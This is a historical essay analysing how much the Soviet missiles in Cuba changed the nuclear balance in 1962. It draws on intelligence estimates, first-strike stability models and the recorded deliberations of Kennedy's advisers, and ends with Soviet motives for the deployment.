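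By 21 October the CIA had a fuller estimate, which it put into briefing notes for foreign heads of government. It expected the sites it had identified to eventually have 36 launchers and 72 missiles, compared with 60 to 65 ICBM launchers in the Soviet Union. The CIA thought these missiles significantly increased the Soviet ability to attack the United States, but it judged their value for retaliation and for a first strike separately.

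The missiles were poor weapons for retaliation. They stood in the open at known locations, and the United States could destroy them without using any of the forces it had assigned to targets in the Soviet Union. The joint evaluation of 18 October noted that Soviet air defence missiles protected the launchers, but the CIA counted only one of those air defence sites with the radar-controlled guns that would normally protect it from low-flying aircraft.

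In a first strike, the Cuban missiles would have reached their targets sooner than Soviet ICBMs, and the early-warning radars would not have detected their approach. These advantages would not have helped missiles that were destroyed before launch. The second missile for each launcher was worth much less than the first, because crews needed four to six hours to reload and American aircraft would have been overhead long before then. For a first strike, the 36 launchers are therefore a better measure of the deployment than the 72 missiles.

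How much the 36 launchers in Cuba added depends on the baseline. They increase the CIA's figure of 60 to 65 Soviet ICBM launchers by 55 to 60 per cent. Garthoff started from 75, which gives an increase of 48 per cent, and wrote that the first salvo would grow by "over 40 percent". Intelligence papers from the same day were also inconsistent. A supplement to the joint evaluation, dated the evening of 21 October, predicted a first salvo of 40 missiles from Cuba and described this as about half of the Soviet ICBM threat, although 40 is well over half of 60 or 65.

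All these percentages also include launchers for the intermediate-range missiles, which the CIA did not expect to be ready until December. Norris notes that the 24 warheads for these missiles never left the ship that brought them.

The Soviet Union was also already building more ICBM launchers at home. In October 1963, American intelligence analysts estimated in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) that it had 105 to 120 operational ICBM launchers, not counting its test range. A year earlier, Garthoff's estimate of 75 launchers plus the 36 in Cuba would have come to 111. Work on all the new launch complexes had begun before December 1961, so they were not a reaction to the crisis. In missiles that could reach the United States, the Cuban deployment would have put Moscow about a year ahead of its own building programme. That could matter a great deal in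 a crisis during that year, but it would not have changed the balance permanently.

A rough calculation complicates the CIA's verdict on retaliation. According to CIA director McCone's notes, McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy on 21 October that an air strike was not certain to destroy all the missiles, and put the probability at 90 per cent. If that meant each launcher had one chance in ten of surviving, a strike on the 24 medium-range launchers would leave an average of 2.4. If an American attack on the Soviet Union destroyed 95 per cent of the 42 ICBMs that Norris counts there, about two would be left. On these assumptions, the Cuban missiles, poor as they were, would have roughly doubled the number of surviving missiles that could hit the United States.

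The 95 per cent figure is invented. An American nuclear attack on Cuba would have been more thorough than an air strike with conventional bombs, and the surviving crews would have needed time to fire. But the example shows why vulnerability alone does not determine a weapon's marginal value. If most of the owner's other missiles would also be destroyed, a few more survivors can make a large difference.

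### What Garthoff's 30 per cent means

Garthoff explained that the Cuban missiles would enlarge the first salvo and also let the Soviet Union cover all the American bomber bases and unprotected ICBM sites, which its ICBM force was too small to do alone. This would expose another 26 American ICBMs and more than 100 B-47s to attack. In the earlier example, this corresponds to moving from the first row of the table to the second, where additional missiles are most valuable.

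He estimated that the number of surviving American weapons "would be decreased by about 30 percent", leaving about 15 per cent of the force. This could mean that the number of survivors falls by three-tenths, from about 21 to 15 per cent of the force, or that the Cuban missiles destroy another 30 per cent of the whole force, reducing the surviving share from 45 to 15 per cent.

Garthoff did not give the size of the force, so the numbers below use Kristensen and Norris's estimate that the United States had some 3,500 nuclear weapons ready to use at the peak of the crisis.

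| Meaning of "about 30 percent" | Survivors without the Cuban bases | Survivors with them | Weapons lost because of the bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-tenths of the survivors | 750 (21%) | 525 (15%) | 225 |
| 30 per cent of the whole force | 1,575 (45%) | 525 (15%) | 1,050 |

Garthoff's list of additional targets makes the first meaning much more likely. According to Norris, Strategic Air Command reached its greatest strength on 4 November, with 2,952 weapons on 1,479 bombers and 182 missiles. That is slightly under two weapons per bomber. At that rate, the extra 26 ICBMs and 100 B-47s would have carried about 213 weapons, close to the 225 in the first row. The United States could have lost 1,050 only if more than 500 additional bombers had been within the Soviet missiles' reach.

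Both rows use the same total, which is generous for a surprise attack because Strategic Air Command had only 1,422 weapons ready on 19 October, before the alert. Applying Garthoff's percentages to that smaller force leaves 213 surviving weapons with the Cuban bases and, without them, 305 by the first meaning or 640 by the second.

Officials could call the first row significant or insignificant, depending on what they wanted the surviving weapons to do. The American war plan of 1961 had 1,060 aim points for an attack with full preparation. With one weapon per aim point, 750 surviving weapons could cover 71 per cent of them and 525 could cover half. An officer who had to carry out that plan would have had good reason to consider the Cuban missiles a serious problem.

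An adviser who wanted only to deter Moscow could accept all of Garthoff's figures and still conclude that the missiles in Cuba made no difference. If half the surviving American weapons reached their targets, 375 would arrive after a Soviet attack without the Cuban bases and about 262 after an attack with them. Both numbers fall between the rows for 200 and 400 one-megaton warheads in McNamara's table of Soviet deaths, which lists 46 million and 68 million killed. Soviet leaders would have faced a catastrophe in either case, and American weapons were larger than the table assumed, averaging 1.8 megatons by Norris's estimate.

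That conclusion still depends on a judgement about Soviet leaders, because in McNamara's table 375 warheads would kill about 12 million more people than 262 would.

Garthoff's calculation was also becoming out of date as he wrote it. He assumed an attack without warning, but by 27 October the United States had been on alert for five days. Norris reports that seven Polaris submarines were ready with 112 missiles, and that B-52s on airborne alert flew 47,168 hours in a month, an average of about 65 aircraft in the air at any moment. Each bomber generally carried two or four bombs. The submarines and airborne bombers therefore had about 240 to 370 weapons that Soviet missiles could not destroy at their bases. Strategic Air Command had also moved 183 B-47s from 15 bases to 32 other locations, so an attacker would need about twice as many missiles to hit each location once.

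Garthoff's figure of 75 Soviet ICBM launchers was probably too high as well. His later comments on the memorandum include a comparison, reproduced by Norris, that gives 44 and lists another 6 separately. With fewer missiles at home, the Soviet Union would have destroyed fewer American weapons in a strike, both before and after the Cuban bases were ready. But the Cuban missiles would have caused a larger share of the damage.

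### From counting survivors to measuring the temptation to strike

In the early 1960s the Pentagon asked Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, to compare every way of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, including missile defences and fallout shelters. *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent's account of his career, reports his main finding that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such measures with a larger attack, and spend less on it than the United States had spent on limiting damage. The study helped shift American policy towards protecting the forces that would retaliate.

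Kent later worked at RAND on how to measure first-strike stability. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* uses the term for a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to attack first. Counting surviving weapons is only part of measuring this, because a government may fear heavy losses if it waits but still have little reason to strike first if striking would be just as bad.

Kent and his colleague David Thaler combined the two considerations in an index. For each side, the analyst estimates the cost of striking first and the cost of being struck first, then divides the first by the second. The index is the product of the two sides' ratios:

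stability index = (A's cost of striking first / A's cost of waiting) × (B's cost of striking first / B's cost of waiting)

"Waiting" here means receiving the other side's first strike and then retaliating. The index is 1 when neither side gains by striking first, and near zero when at least one side gains a lot.

Suppose each side would suffer a loss of 80 if it struck first and 100 if it waited. The index is (80/100) × (80/100), or 0.64. Country A then places unprotected missiles close to B. A can now destroy more of B's forces in a surprise attack, so A's loss from striking first falls to 70 and B's loss from waiting rises to 110. A's loss from waiting stays at 100, because B would destroy the missiles at the start. The index drops to (70/100) × (80/110), or about 0.51. B now has a stronger reason to strike first, even though A deployed the missiles.

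If A had instead put missiles on hidden submarines, and those missiles were too inaccurate to destroy B's forces, B would suffer more retaliation after striking first. If that loss rises from 80 to 95 and nothing else changes, the index rises from 0.64 to 0.76. This deployment would make war less tempting, whereas the first made it more tempting, even though both add missiles.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found no undue instability between the superpowers and argued that the types of weapons and how each side based them affected stability more than the totals did. Cutting the totals without improving the basing could even reduce stability. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) added missile defences to the model and concluded that nationwide defences would generally weaken stability. A defence can stop the few missiles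 left after a first strike more easily than it can stop a full attack, so it most helps the side that strikes first.

The index depends on the costs assigned to strikes, which are hard to justify. An analyst has to decide how bad it is to lose 20 cities and how much a government cares about damage it fails to inflict on its rival. Canavan's *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* derives the sizes and costs of first and second strikes for missiles that carry several warheads each, but the mathematics cannot show how a leader would feel about the result. The index is more useful for comparing two deployments under the same assumptions than for deciding whether a score of 0.51 is safe.

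More recent models again estimate how many weapons would survive an attack. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Lieber and Press simulated an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces at their normal peacetime alert and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying all of them. This result depended heavily on the alert level, because submarines in port and mobile missiles in their garages are easy targets, and a crisis would give Russia a reason to move them.

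*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the same two authors, estimates that an American submarine missile warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance in 2017. If two warheads are fired at each of 200 silos, the survival formula gives 166 surviving silos at the 1985 probability and eight at the 2017 probability. Better accuracy did more than any plausible forward deployment could have, and it did not require a base on an ally's soil. However, accuracy is useless against mobile missiles unless the attacker can find them, so for them p depends mostly on tracking.

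In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang applied an exchange model to a much smaller arsenal, China's. He found that China's ability to retaliate after an American first strike was not assured and never had been. In his view, Beijing had long accepted this because it thought a rival unsure of destroying every Chinese weapon would not attack. His result predates the roughly 300 additional missile silos that analysts found in satellite images in 2021. An attacker would have to cover each new silo, even if some are empty.

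### What the models leave out

An exchange calculation counts the weapons that still work, but crews also need an order to fire them. Suppose 525 weapons survive and there is an even chance that somebody with authority can reach their crews. Multiplying gives about 262 usable weapons, which is misleading because it is more likely that nearly all the weapons are available or that hardly any are. A second command post might improve the chance of reaching the crews, but more bombers would not.

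A forward missile that can reach the capital in 13 minutes may destroy few weapons but kill the people who would order retaliation, and this could be its most important effect. Garthoff's figures cover the loss of bombers and ICBMs, but not of the president. The US military did worry about its warning and communications in 1962. According to Norris, Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that its crew could report if the radar went dead, a possible sign that a Soviet attack had begun.

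The models also treat p as known, but in practice it comes from tests under conditions unlike those of a war. Norris points out that the United States has fired a missile from a submarine and detonated its nuclear warhead only once, in May 1962. An attacker planning to destroy dozens of targets within minutes would rely on equipment, crews and intelligence that had never been used together for anything similar.

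Even with better estimates of p, a leader would still wonder about the worst outcome. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) modelled the people who make the decision. The 1963 intelligence estimate shows how far leaders' plans can differ from what a force calculation might suggest. Soviet doctrine held that the side striking first gained enormous advantages, yet the analysts saw no evidence that Moscow was planning a force that could neutralise American forces in a single blow. They also thought Moscow was willing to accept considerable vulnerability for a long time.

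The expected number of survivors leaves out much of what would make a leader hesitate. If each of the 24 medium-range launchers in Cuba had a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed in the air strike, 2.4 would survive on average. The chance of destroying all 24 would be 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8 per cent. Norris thinks that just one of the missiles' one-megaton warheads would have killed hundreds of thousands of people in or near an American city, even with the missile's poor accuracy.

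## What Kennedy's advisers concluded in October 1962

Garthoff wrote his estimate of the surviving American weapons on 27 October, a week after Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade over an air strike. Kennedy's advisers on that choice had argued about the missiles' military value with hardly any figures. Most of the civilians who spoke about it thought the missiles had little military value, but nearly everyone wanted them gone, even at some risk of war.

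The advisers' arguments survive in unusual detail because Kennedy secretly recorded meetings in the Cabinet Room. The records of other meetings are minutes or notes, which are less reliable about exact words.

### "Substantially" or "not at all"

On the morning of 16 October, Kennedy asked what the Russians could gain by putting missiles in Cuba. He guessed that they were not satisfied with their ICBMs (transcript, JFK Library, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, 1996). General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that a base for shorter-range missiles would supplement the Soviet ICBMs.

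McNamara was more worried about individual missiles than about their total number. He wanted any air strike to come before the crews could fire, because even a few launches would almost certainly cause chaos in part of the East Coast. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who was thinking of a launch ordered by Khrushchev, replied that it would mean general nuclear war, so destroying every missile on the ground was not critical. McNamara was worried about a launch without Khrushchev's order, and answered that nobody knew how well Moscow could communicate with the sites or control the warheads.

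The group met again at 6.30 that evening. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked the question that most of the later argument is about, "How gravely does this change the strategic balance?" McNamara said he had asked the Chiefs much the same question that afternoon and they had answered "substantially". His own view was "not at all". Bundy seemed to lean towards McNamara's view, according to JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* (1996).

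The Chiefs' answer that the missiles changed the strategic balance "substantially" comes second-hand from McNamara, who disagreed with it. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* was made in 1976 from transcripts of the Chiefs' meetings and later released, with a few lines still secret. In these notes, McNamara asks the Chiefs whether they would attack missiles that were ready to fire, and they say yes. The released text contains neither a question about the strategic balance nor the word "substantially".

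According to the notes, the Chiefs did agree that morning that the threat was serious enough to require force. General McKee, standing in for the head of the Air Force, feared that Castro could answer any American move by threatening to retaliate. General David Shoup of the Marines wondered if Moscow was trying to threaten the United States from Cuba without exposing the Soviet Union to a nuclear reply. Neither concern was about how many American bombers would survive an attack.

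Taylor took a position between McNamara and the Chiefs. He granted that the missiles in Cuba were "just a few more missiles" aimed at the United States, but said they could become a "rather important adjunct and reinforcement" to Soviet striking power. Nobody knew how many more would follow. He also said that missiles there meant much more to Americans than missiles in the Soviet Union.

Kennedy then described what might happen if he waited. Once the warheads were in place, attacking Cuba would be too risky. The Soviets would keep building up their bases and start to squeeze the West in Berlin. He conceded that it might not matter whether the missile that killed you came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away.

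Robert Kennedy worried about South America. If trouble broke out in Venezuela a year later and Washington wanted to send troops, Castro could threaten to fire the missiles if they moved. Edwin Martin, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, pointed out that the missiles could not reach Venezuela, and McNamara replied that they could reach the United States. Martin thought the direct threat mattered less than the impression that Washington had passively allowed the missiles into Cuba.

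The president broke in: "Last month I said we weren't going to", referring to his public refusal to accept such weapons. He said he should have declared that the United States didn't care, but now that it had said the opposite, doing nothing would increase its risks. Then he asked what difference the missiles made, since the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway", and called the struggle as much political as military.

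Kennedy was not entirely consistent. He argued that nearby missiles made little difference, but later in the same meeting he still wondered why Khrushchev had placed them in Cuba if they added so little to Soviet strength. He said it was as if the United States had suddenly put a large number of medium-range missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddam dangerous". Someone, probably Bundy, reminded him that the United States had done so.

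After Kennedy left, McNamara went further and told the others that he did not think there was a military problem at all. He called it "a domestic, political problem" because the administration had announced that it would act if Cuba acquired the means to attack the United States, and now it had to. To meet that promise, he outlined a plan for constant surveillance of the sites, a search of every ship to keep out more weapons, and a warning that any sign of a launch would bring a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, objected that to the American people "action" meant military action. McNamara admitted that his plan did not look very acceptable, but told his colleagues to wait until they had worked on the other options.

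### The agreement of 17 October

The next day, Sorensen (1962) tried to record the group's position in *Summary of Agreed Facts and Premises, Possible Courses of Action*. He listed three points about the missiles as "generally agreed". The United States had to assume that they were the start of a larger build-up. Even when fully operational, they "do not significantly alter the balance of power". The United States still could not tolerate them so close to its shore "if our courage and our commitments are ever to be believed".

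Sorensen defined the balance by the megatonnage that could land on the United States. He said the missiles would not significantly increase that amount, even after a surprise American attack on the Soviet Union. This measures Soviet retaliation and leaves out what the missiles could do in a Soviet first strike, where Garthoff later found a large effect. An adviser could therefore accept Sorensen's statement and still believe that the missiles seriously endangered the American bomber force.

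It is also unclear who had agreed. "Generally agreed" fairly describes what McNamara, Bundy and perhaps Kennedy thought, but not the view of the government as a whole, because the military leaders responsible for planning for nuclear war disagreed. By McNamara's own account, the Chiefs had told him the day before that the balance would change substantially, and Taylor had argued for something in between.

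Even the civilians were less united than Sorensen's third point suggests. McNamara's package would have left the missiles already in Cuba in place. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) shows that on 18 October Bundy favoured taking no action because he feared for Berlin. He changed his mind overnight and supported a surprise air strike. So two of Kennedy's closest defence advisers at least considered living with weapons that the group supposedly found intolerable.

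Sorensen wrote that the United States could not tolerate the "known presence" of the missiles. The word "known" suggests that he was thinking about whether others would trust American promises, since a secret missile could not damage that trust. He expected European allies to reply that they had got used to living near Soviet medium-range missiles and that Americans could too. He thought this reply had "some logic but little weight", but didn't explain why.

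His list of open questions was longer than his list of agreements. The group did not know why Moscow had sent the missiles, or whether Soviet commanders in Cuba would hold their fire if American aircraft attacked them. It also could not decide whether an attack would harm the alliance more than inaction would, although the alliance was a large part of the reason for acting.

### The Chiefs meet the president

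Photographs that analysts read on 18 October also showed sites for the longer-range IRBMs. According to Walter Poole's 2011 official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Taylor told the White House that until the previous day he had been far from convinced that a big showdown was necessary. But the IRBMs needed permanent sites, which an air strike could not remove for good because "you can't destroy a hole in the ground". He now thought an invasion was necessary, though by the next morning he supported only preparations for one.

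Kennedy met all five Chiefs on the morning of 19 October. By then he was leaning towards a blockade, while they wanted a surprise attack on every important military target in Cuba. The Chiefs disagreed with one another about the missiles' military value, and Naftali and Zelikow's transcript has the fullest record of their views.

General Earle Wheeler of the Army came closest to saying that the missiles changed the strategic balance "substantially". He said the Soviet Union had few ICBMs and a weaker air force than it probably wanted, so the Cuban missiles gave it "a sort of a quantum jump" in its ability to damage the United States. He made this point second, after saying that American prestige would suffer in Latin America and probably worldwide if Khrushchev announced a Soviet base in Cuba and Washington seemed unable or unwilling to respond.

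General Curtis LeMay, who had built up Strategic Air Command and now led the Air Force, said that the missiles would make Soviet attacks more accurate against some 50 targets that Moscow could already hit. He too thought this gain mattered less than "the big thing," which was blackmail against the United States and any South American country that Cuba and the Soviets might decide to operate against. Admiral George Anderson of the Navy talked about how to remove the missiles and said almost nothing about how much they added to Soviet strength.

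Shoup said he doubted that the missiles in Cuba added much. The United States had lived for many months with a far greater threat from the Soviet Union, he said, and had not attacked the Soviets. He found this hard to reconcile with the sudden anxiety about Cuba and thought other nations would too. He also argued that the Soviets had much better ways to attack the United States if they wanted to.

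However, Shoup also gave a military reason for concern that nobody else had raised. As the force in Cuba grew, the United States would have to keep more and more troops, ships and aircraft ready to deal with it, making them unavailable for Berlin, South Vietnam or Korea. Missiles in Cuba would therefore tie down American forces even if nobody ever fired them, and would tie down about as many whether or not the Soviet Union had hundreds of other weapons at home. Shoup concluded that if Kennedy wanted to eliminate the threat, he should do it completely. Although Shoup had questioned the reason for acting, he could consistently recommend a large operation, because even a small threat can take a large force to remove.

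Kennedy answered the Chiefs with a version of the saturation argument. He argued that if the Soviets did not have enough ICBMs already, they would have them in a year. These might be less accurate, but Moscow could aim them at cities, and whether 80 million or 100 million people died, "you're talking about the destruction of a country". The existence of the Cuban missiles "does add to the danger but doesn't create it". Accuracy matters a lot against the specific military targets LeMay had in mind, but hardly at all against the cities Kennedy was thinking about.

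Taylor conceded that, by logic, the United States ought to be able to deter missiles in Cuba just as it deterred those in the Soviet Union. But he worried that Castro might one day get hold of them, though he did not think Castro had done so yet. He also warned that once the missiles were in place, Washington could never again talk about invading Cuba. Kennedy, at least that morning, was not concerned about this loss of American freedom of action, and answered that the United States did not really have to invade Cuba.

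The Chiefs' recommendations show less about how much the missiles mattered to them than their statements do. They had already asked for an invasion in April 1962, when Cuba had no Soviet missiles. According to the official Joint Chiefs of Staff history, they saw invasion as the only solution to the problem of Castro, who they thought would spread subversion in Latin America and might offer Moscow bases. They could therefore have recommended invasion again in October without thinking the missiles were very important.

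On 16 October they agreed that if Kennedy was willing to hit only the missile sites, they would advise him to do nothing. A strike that narrow would use up the advantage of surprise and leave Cuban aircraft free to attack Florida, where low-level air defences were poor. They may still have thought the missiles were important, but they considered a Cuba with missiles less dangerous than a partial attack.

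### Why they took the risk

The most direct reason to act was that Kennedy had promised to. On 4 September he said that "the gravest issues would arise" if there were evidence of offensive Soviet weapons in Cuba. On 13 September he added that if Cuba became an offensive base "of significant capacity" for the Soviet Union, the United States would do whatever was necessary to protect its security. As late as 19 September, American intelligence concluded that putting medium-range missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy, so Kennedy seemed unlikely to have to act on these warnings.

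Kennedy's warnings had made it hard for him to back down. Bundy pointed out on 16 October that Moscow had in all probability decided on the deployment before Kennedy gave them, so they had come too late to stop it.

Berlin was the second reason, and Kennedy came back to it more often than to anything else when he met the Chiefs. The city's safety depended on Soviet leaders believing that the United States would fight for it. Taylor told him that American strength anywhere in the world rested on the credibility of the country's response, and that failing to respond in Cuba would endanger that credibility in Berlin. Kennedy agreed, and he also expected Khrushchev to wait two or three months until all the missiles were ready and then press his demands in Berlin.

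But Kennedy thought that attacking Cuba might lose Berlin too. Khrushchev could seize the city in reply, leaving the United States no option but to fire nuclear weapons, which Kennedy called "a hell of an alternative". He thought Europeans, who cared a great deal about Berlin and very little about Cuba, would blame the trigger-happy Americans for losing the city. LeMay argued instead that the Soviets would push harder in Berlin if the United States did nothing and would probably not retaliate if it acted firmly.

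So Berlin was a reason both to remove the missiles and to be careful about how it was done. The official Joint Chiefs of Staff history supports the Chiefs' doubts about the need for caution, because historians have found no evidence that Soviet leaders were preparing a reprisal against West Berlin. Kennedy could not have known that, and his belief about the danger explains his choice.

The third reason was military after all. Few of the advisers thought the deployment would stop at the missiles in the first photographs. On 16 October the CIA's deputy director spoke of 16 or possibly 24 missiles. Four days later, JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) recorded 16 ready to fire, and Kennedy expected about 50 by mid-December. Taylor had said on the 19th that this was why he had changed his mind. Earlier in the week he had thought the Soviets would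 only use Cuba to needle the United States with mobile missiles, but now he saw an organised base.

An adviser who thought that the first 16 missiles made no difference could reasonably worry about the next 50 or 100. The blockade answered this fear better than it answered any of the others. It could do nothing about missiles that were already on the island, and Anderson complained that it amounted to locking the barn door after the horse had been stolen. But it could stop the force from growing, which was McNamara's first aim when he argued for it on 20 October. (He wanted to negotiate the removal of the rest and was ready to offer something in return.)

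Domestic politics came up less often, though congressional elections were less than three weeks away. McNamara listed "serious political trouble in the United States" among the disadvantages of a blockade. Kennedy expected "terrific" political heat at home after his television speech, and LeMay had told him that many citizens would consider a blockade and talks a weak response.

If Kennedy had cared only about the elections, though, the blockade would have been an odd choice. His advisers had told him that it would cause trouble at home, be slow and possibly make the country look weak. An air strike would have matched the public's idea of action. But a war over Berlin would also have hurt the president's party, so his choice of a blockade is evidence against only the crudest version of the domestic explanation.

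Kennedy's attitude to the Soviet aircraft in Cuba is better evidence of his motives than most of his general statements. Along with the missiles, Moscow had sent Il-28 light bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons. Taylor wanted to destroy both the missiles and the bombers. Kennedy said on 20 October that he was prepared to live with the bombers. He said that 50 planes did not affect the balance of power, but that the missiles were "an entirely different matter".

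That sounds like a reversal of what he had told the Chiefs the day before, but Kennedy was drawing the line where he thought other governments would draw it. In the minutes, he has just been talking about how differently the missiles would affect Latin America, and he later contrasts the conventional build-up with the missiles' psychological impact throughout the world. Someone adding up the damage Soviet forces in Cuba could do would have worried about both kinds of weapon. Kennedy moved the line in November, when he insisted that the bombers leave too.

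Kennedy chose the blockade plan on 20 October and asked for an air strike on the missiles alone to be ready within days. That evening, Taylor told the Chiefs that it had not been one of their better days. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*, he explained that the president did not want a Pearl Harbor on the American record and wanted to protect unprepared allies from retaliation. Taylor had assured Kennedy that the Chiefs opposed the decision but would back it completely.

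### McNamara looks back

McNamara gave his own account 24 years later in a television history interview, American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara, 1986* (1986). He said that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 300. He said this 20-to-1 advantage was not usable military power, because no American first strike could have destroyed enough Soviet warheads to prevent unacceptable damage from the rest. The Soviets had no usable first strike either, before or after they put missiles in Cuba, so in this sense the missiles did not change the military balance.

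McNamara's figures show a larger American advantage than some later counts do. With Kristensen and Norris's 3,500 American weapons, the ratio would be about 12 to one. His argument would be the same at either ratio, because it rests on the premise that no responsible president would risk even a few warheads on American cities, which is the saturation argument again. He was judging only whether either side could win by striking first, so even if Wheeler's "quantum jump" was real, he would still say that nothing had changed.

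The recordings confirm that McNamara said "not at all" at the time, so the view he gave in the interview was not invented afterwards. But he described the politics differently. In 1962 he called the missiles a domestic political problem. In 1986 he no longer mentioned domestic politics, and said instead that accepting the missiles would have frightened allies and Latin American countries into changing their policies, and that there had been a strong possibility of the Soviets expanding their forces in the hemisphere.

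McNamara warned the interviewer that he no longer remembered everything clearly. He was also arguing for a position in an ongoing debate. By 1986 he believed that nuclear weapons had no military use except to deter other nuclear weapons, and he hoped this view would be common within five or six years. A crisis in which an enormous nuclear advantage turned out to be useless suited his argument well. He insisted that the United States had prevailed because of its superior conventional forces in the Caribbean and that it was "absolutely wrong" to credit its nuclear superiority.

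McNamara's one large fear about the missiles was that a Cuban sergeant or a Soviet second lieutenant would fire one without orders during an attack. He did not think the Politburo would order a launch from Cuba, even if the United States invaded. This fear, which had little to do with the strategic balance, fits what he had told Rusk on the first morning. When he said that the missiles changed nothing, he was talking about what governments could deliberately achieve with them.

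### Which reason decided

Historians have argued about these motives since the 1960s, often while addressing different questions. Some ask whether the Cuban missiles would have changed the nuclear balance, while others ask whether the United States' large existing lead affected how the two governments behaved.

Albert Wohlstetter, who had led the RAND study of bomber bases, and the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Controlling the Risks in Cuba* (1965) that the missiles mattered militarily as well as politically, because missiles so close to American bomber bases would have strengthened a Soviet first strike. They also thought that American nuclear and local strength had helped to keep the crisis under control. They wrote long before the recordings of Kennedy's meetings with his advisers became public, so they could analyse the forces but not what the advisers had told each other about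 them.

Marc Trachtenberg had transcripts from the first day of the crisis when he wrote *The Influence of Nuclear Weapons in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1985). He found no sign that Kennedy and his advisers had decided to be tough because of how the two arsenals compared. American nuclear superiority gave them little comfort because they feared any nuclear war. Trachtenberg thought that this superiority did affect the Soviets, who behaved cautiously and did not match the American nuclear alert. He disagreed with McNamara, who denied that nuclear superiority had any part in the outcome.

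The recordings support Trachtenberg about the American side, at least up to 20 October. Nearly all of Kennedy's remarks about the balance concern what the Soviets could do to American cities. When Wheeler and LeMay brought up the military effects that interested the Wohlstetters, he changed the subject to casualties or to Berlin. The Wohlstetters may still have been right that the missiles would have improved a Soviet first strike, as Garthoff's estimate also suggests. Kennedy may have misjudged the military effect or been uninterested in it, so his remarks don't show that it was small.

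In a separate argument about domestic politics, some critics claimed that Kennedy had risked a nuclear war to protect his reputation and his party. In *Domestic Politics and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1990), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow took the domestic pressure seriously but did not think it could explain everything, because Kennedy was also willing to make a concession over the Jupiters that would have hurt him at home if it had become public.

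Domestic and foreign motives are hard to separate here, even in principle, because Kennedy's September warnings were promises to both American voters and Khrushchev. Breaking them would have lost Kennedy votes and might have led Khrushchev to test him in Berlin. The critics who attacked him for weakness would have made the same argument about credibility that Taylor made in private.

The recordings show which reasons the advisers gave each other, and they rule out some accounts, such as the claim that everyone believed the missiles had overturned the nuclear balance. They cannot show which reason was decisive, because the warnings, Berlin, the expected build-up and the voters at home all supported the same demand. If any one of these reasons was enough by itself, removing another would have changed nothing, but the recordings cannot show what Kennedy would have done without it.

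On the first evening, Kennedy wished he had said a month earlier that the United States didn't care. This is the closest he came to saying whether he would have accepted the missiles if he had not warned against them. Taken literally, it means he might have. But he said it in half-finished sentences, on a day when he was angry at having been deceived, and three days later he told the Chiefs that doing nothing would mean trouble over Berlin in any case.

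Kennedy knew the meetings were being recorded, and he was often trying to persuade the people in the room. He had a reason to play down how much the missiles added to Soviet military strength when he spoke to the Chiefs, who wanted a large attack, and to play it up when he spoke to the public. On 16 October, when the group was discussing whether to call the missiles Soviet or Cuban, Bundy remarked that "what we say for political purposes and what we think are not identical here".

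## What Moscow expected from the missiles and how it controlled them

On the first evening of the crisis, Kennedy could not see why Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba if they added so little to Soviet strength. Four main explanations have since come from Soviet records and witnesses. These sources also show that Moscow had sent smaller nuclear weapons, which Soviet officers on the island were physically able to fire without Moscow's help.

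### Why Khrushchev sent them

Khrushchev said the missiles were meant to protect Cuba. On the evening of 22 October, a few hours before Kennedy's television speech, he told the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, that he had not meant to start a war. The meeting notes, in the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 60*, record him saying "we wanted to intimidate and restrain the USA" over Cuba. This is better evidence than his public statements because he was speaking privately to colleagues who had approved the plan. But he also feared that an American attack was coming, which gave him a reason to describe the operation in the most defensible way.

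The size of the deployment is harder to explain as a defence of Cuba. Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, and Matvei Zakharov, who headed the general staff, sent Khrushchev a plan for it on 24 May 1962. *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* called for 24 launchers for R-12 missiles (the MRBMs that the U-2 later photographed), 16 launchers for the longer-range R-14s, and some 44,000 troops. An American invasion would have killed many of these troops, and by Schelling's reasoning about the Berlin garrison, that prospect could have protected Cuba without any missiles, provided Washington knew the troops were there.

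The second explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to narrow the American lead in long-range weapons. Norris counts 42 ICBMs in the Soviet Union, and the 40 planned launchers would have almost doubled that number. Garthoff (1988) reported in *Cuban Missile Crisis: The Soviet Story* that many Soviet officials privately gave this as the main purpose. Sergo Mikoyan, whose father Anastas was Khrushchev's deputy, put the defence of Cuba first. That had been the official line since 28 October 1962, when it allowed Moscow to present Kennedy's promise not to invade as a success. The officials who contradicted it had less to gain from doing so, but they were speaking 25 years after the decision, and several of Garthoff's sources would not let him name them.

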